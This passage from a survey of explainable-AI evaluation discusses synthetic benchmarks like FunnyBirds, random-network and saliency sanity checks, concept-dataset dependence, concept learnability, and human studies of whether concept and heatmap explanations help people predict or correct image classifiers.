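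Some of their results are hard to interpret for this reason. No method matched the cedar waxwing's white undertail well. The researchers infer that the network doesn't detect it, but the network might equally use it and the methods have missed it. DCNE also split the Bohemian waxwing's two white wing stripes into separate heatmaps, which lowered its score even though it had found both. One group of cedar waxwing heatmaps matched no field mark, and the researchers connected it with the website's remark that these birds perch at the tips of thin branches. If the network does rely on branches, this was perhaps the explanation's most valuable finding, but it didn't count toward the score.

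### How far synthetic answers carry over

The birds in FunnyBirds are cartoons, so a network can tell them apart by a few bold parts without detecting subtle details such as a faint stripe above the eye. Hesse and colleagues defend this by comparing their dataset to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control, and they recommend using it alongside tests on photographs. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and report that the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is a fair defence of the negative findings, since there is little reason to trust a method on photographs of real birds if it can't rank five cartoon parts, but a method that can rank them may still fail on photographs.

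Like the ablations of dog parts, the answer key understates the importance of parts that can stand in for each other, because the program removes only one part at a time. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification and note that most heatmaps make it too, by giving each feature its own importance. The key also can't separate the effect of a part's colour from that of its shape, which is another limitation it shares with heatmaps. The program could separate them by swapping a beak for one that differs only in colour or only in shape, if the set of parts includes such a pair.

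Other researchers have built synthetic tests for different purposes. *FunnyNodules* (2025) offers a customisable medical dataset for checking explanations. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate labelled datasets for concept bottleneck models. They control properties such as concept choice and label quality so they can trace a failure to the model's design or its data.

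*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies part of the FunnyBirds approach to photographs. It fine-tunes networks on ImageNet images with missing patches, so that the gaps are familiar, and then compares each heatmap with the effect of deleting one patch at a time. Because the patches don't correspond to parts such as the beak, the test can't check explanations that name parts. As with FunnyBirds, training on incomplete images teaches a network to manage without any one feature, so it may spread its reliance more widely than an ordinary classifier would. The measured effects therefore apply to the specially trained network, and a CUB classifier already in use may depend on different features.

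## Control experiments: random networks, other concept datasets and human readers

FunnyBirds can only check explanations of networks trained on its cartoon birds. For any other classifier, researchers can run a control experiment, which doesn't require a known correct explanation. They change one thing, such as the network's weights or the concept dataset, and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

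### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. If a scan has 45,000 spots containing only noise, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the significance test, about 45 will pass.

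Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that explanations of neural networks produce similar false discoveries. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe trained on the activations could still tell positive from negative sentences better than chance. Random layers scramble the information in their input without erasing it, so the probe can learn to recover part of it.

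They therefore propose comparing a trained network with many random copies. The investigator trains the same kind of probe on the trained network and on *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

For example, if a probe for "red wing" is 90% accurate on a trained bird classifier, and probes on 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since its smallest possible value is then 1/21.

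Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The third task used a different language model and predicted a place's location from its name. The random copies of this model kept its trained word representations, which already contained much of the geographic information, and the trained model clearly outperformed them only in its final layers.

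All three experiments used language models, but image classifiers should have the same problem. A convolutional layer with random weights still computes weighted sums of pixel values, so a probe could probably detect red from its activations. Méloux and colleagues also cite others' work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random language models.

Besides randomising the whole network, an investigator can shuffle the training labels, randomise a single block of layers or rotate the activations. The choice depends on the method. Rotating a layer makes no difference to a linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match, but it is a useful control for methods that name individual units, as the rotated AlexNet showed.

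The random-network test can detect explanations that do not depend on training, but not concepts that the network learned and does not use. In the blackbird example, training may well have sharpened the network's response to red shoulders, so a shoulder probe could beat every random network even if the classifier relied on the reeds. The test can also reject a concept that the trained network uses. If "red" is just as easy to read from a random network, its probe fails the test, although the trained network may depend on red. TCAV's comparison with random directions is a different control that keeps the trained network and replaces the concept images.

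### Heatmaps that barely change

Testing explanations on random networks is an older idea. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the heatmaps at each step. In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the original network learned.

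When the network's weights were randomised, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced heatmaps that hardly changed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation heatmap by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

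In the Integrated Gradients heatmap, the outline of a junco stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. But the signs of the values changed almost at once, and their rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero, which someone looking at the heatmap could easily have missed.

In a test in the previous section, a larger share of each concept's heatmap fell on the correct bird part with Guided Grad-CAM than with Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM is one of the methods that failed, so its higher figures may partly reflect where the edges are in the photographs.

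Researchers still use the check, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network "a very low bar". They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against rival explanations. The investigator specifies which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation *e* is then

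*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*(network), *S*ₑ(*q*))]

where *q* is a question drawn from the chosen set, *q*(network) is the true answer, *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and *D* measures the difference. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them.

One of their examples, adapted to birds, shows how a tie can arise. Suppose units A and B both output 1 for a red bird and 0 for any other, and the network answers "cardinal" if either is 1. We could explain the answer by saying that the network uses A, B or both. If an explanation leaves out a unit, switching that unit off never changes the answer, so all three explanations fit every photograph. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't break the tie, because using only A is as simple as using only B.

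The investigator then shows the network a brown bird and forces A to 1. The network outputs "cardinal", which the explanation "B alone" does not predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only "both". Further tests can rule out more explanations but cannot restore any.

The framework leaves the choice of questions to the investigator. If all of them concern ordinary photographs, red shoulders and reeds may both remain possible explanations. Even then, reporting both would be more honest than picking the one that sounds right. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding interventions that distinguish between candidate explanations is an unsolved problem in large networks.

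### The same network, another concept dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the concept dataset. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. The two datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, are part of Broden, the collection used for Network Dissection. An explanation of the network should not depend much on which dataset the investigator uses.

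A linear model was first fitted to predict the network's answers from people's concept labels. The leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K labels, but plaything and road with Pascal labels. For "cornfield", the leading concepts with Pascal labels were tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard.

They then applied Network Dissection to 123 units that matched a concept in both datasets. About half got very different names in the two datasets (60 by the paper's main count and 69 in its appendix).

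| Unit | Name from ADE20K (IoU) | Name from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Aeroplane (0.189) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |

Only the first two differences are harmless. Just 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their names, so Ramaswamy and colleagues do not think that units with several meanings explain the disagreement. The method may instead give a broad unit the nearest name on the list. If unit 55 of InceptionV1 detects V shapes, the method would label it "cat" with a dataset of pets and "car" with a dataset of traffic.

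TCAV's directions also changed between datasets. For 32 concepts common enough in both, the probes performed well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

This does not prove that the probes learned different concepts. In the earlier example of red plumage and bright light, the best direction for reading redness was (1, −1), because subtracting unit B cancelled the light. If every photograph in another dataset has the same lighting, unit A is enough and the direction can be (1, 0). Each direction reads redness correctly in its own dataset. But TCAV treats the direction as the concept, so for the forest species in that example, switching from one dataset to the other changes the TCAV score for "red" from 1 to 0, although the network is the same.

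Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed instead of the whole room. To measure how much such differences matter, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on each dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer could use all the network's features but reproduced only 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20K. The researchers recommend choosing a concept dataset that resembles the network's training images.

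Some of the disagreement could also be sampling noise. Splitting one dataset in half and explaining the network twice would show how much.

Swapping datasets reveals when an explanation depends on the investigator's images, but not which of two conflicting explanations is right. It also does not reveal errors that both datasets share. For example, if red-winged blackbirds perch among reeds in both datasets, the two explanations can agree but still be wrong.

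*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) compared concept scores for retinal images from a segmentation model and a vision-language model by hiding parts of each image and measuring how the scores changed. The segmentation model located concepts better, while the vision-language model's scores for blood vessels were more faithful by the paper's measure. Neither model was better for every concept, so an audit of one concept is weak evidence about the others.

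### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a prediction of "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed and infers the bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that this is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and compared how well these classifiers detected the concepts with how well the explained models recognised their classes.

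They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain the concept above those that do not. They adjusted it as though every concept and class were equally common, because rare ones otherwise score lower.

| Dataset | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

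They also examined ten scene classes with a method that splits a network's score among concept directions. For every class, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door (9.6%).

The comparison favors the classes over the concepts, because the class scores come from networks trained on those classes, while the concept classifiers use features trained for another task. Using features from a scene network made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on concepts either. On CUB, errors in the attribute labels would lower the concept scores further.

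Ramaswamy and colleagues seem to go too far in calling learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation, because several weak clues can support a strong conclusion. If three independent detectors are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms from poor detectors for toilets, showers and bathtubs. A very low learnability score is still a good reason to doubt that a network relies heavily on a concept, but a high one is no evidence that it does, since the sky is easy to detect whether or not a network uses it.

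### How many concepts can a reader use?

An explanation can be faithful and still useless to the person reading it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photograph and a list of concepts and ticked the concepts they could see. For each of four scene types, the interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts, and the scene type with the highest total counted as the participant's prediction of the network's answer. A comparison group saw ten example images of each scene type instead of concepts.

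| Explanation | Median time per image | Visible concepts ticked | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks led to the network's answer, so every wrong prediction in the concept groups came from wrong ticks. The advantage over example images was at most five points, which could easily be chance, because individual scores varied by more than 20 points around the average and most groups had 25 people.

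Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each size matched the network. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. The limit mainly reflects preference, because people already missed more concepts at 16 than at 8, while their predictions were about equally accurate at every length. A rule with 85 bird attributes is still far too long.

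### Learning to predict the network

Showing the explanation during the test makes the task easier, since the explanation may give away the answer. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) withheld explanations during the test. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 in each of three tasks, which researchers later reused to test CRAFT. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and a heatmap, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. The utility score divides their accuracy by the accuracy of people who never saw an explanation, so a score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit.

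| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, an average over noisy copies | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The control heatmap highlights whatever stands out in the image, regardless of the network. It gave no clear benefit, so the gains on the husky/wolf and leaf tasks did not come just from having something extra to look at. The type of explanation accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores for huskies and wolves and 4% for leaves, while no method helped with foxes.

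Colin and colleagues also scored the heatmaps by deleting pixels, the usual test of faithfulness. Those scores did not predict which heatmaps helped people, and some of the least useful methods scored among the most faithful. Heatmaps helped least when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, as the ears of two kinds of fox or the breasts of two kinds of sparrow would. They suspect that people then need to know what the network detects as well as where. This is a reason to name concepts, but CRAFT supplies that information and did not help people with the foxes either.

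*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. Its 19 studies, with 50 people each, used CUB birds and ImageNet objects. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate species, without the names, and chose the correct species. The table shows the results for birds.

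| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species chosen, when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree, a decision tree of prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but no group judged predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations contributed to this trust. When the network was wrong, people given Grad-CAM explanations chose the right species only 26.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

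Participants also guessed which of the four species the network had chosen. For BagNet, they only had to find the strongest heatmap, but they guessed correctly 50.4% of the time even when the network was right. BagNet's heatmaps ranked first on FunnyBirds, so an explanation can score well when tested against known parts and still be hard for people to read.

None of these explanations names concepts. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE for hiding the prototypes' activation values and sorting the prototypes by class, which is not how such models reach a decision.

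### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies test whether people recognise a concept. Elisha and colleagues had 58 people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked for the intruder among images meant to show one concept. These tasks measure plausibility, and people could do well on them with concepts the network never uses.

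Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, examined what people infer from such images. Thirty-three participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger and explained each decision with similar images. Participants reacted strongly when those images showed the person in the wrong position relative to the tracks. They also gave lower ratings when the position was right and only the actions varied, such as walking in one image and standing in another. These ratings were about as low as when every image showed the same wrong action, although Müller had expected participants to see the variety as a sign that the AI had grasped the general idea. Readers may therefore prefer a narrow concept to a correct general one.

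In the largest of the recent studies, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models as assistants. They analysed data from 705 participants, of whom 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent and 342 told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight. The models used only six concepts, such as "striped chest" for the sparrows.

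| Help with the emails | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The model's answer | 81% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts, which the user could change | 83% |

The three kinds of help did not differ significantly overall. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right on 68% of emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is more encouraging than HIVE's results, though the corrected *p*-value was only just below 0.05. Across both experiments, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts helped more than the answer alone only when people found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and actively changed them.

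The study measures how well people classify emails and birds but doesn't test how well they understand the model. For example, a concept score could help someone identify a sparrow's species even if the score came from the wrong part of the bird.

Tests with readers catch explanations that are too long, too vague or merely persuasive, but they can miss a false concept that usually appears with the true one, as in the blackbird example. The husky task guarded against this because the network was wrong on half of the images, so a participant who judged by the animal would have scored only 50%.
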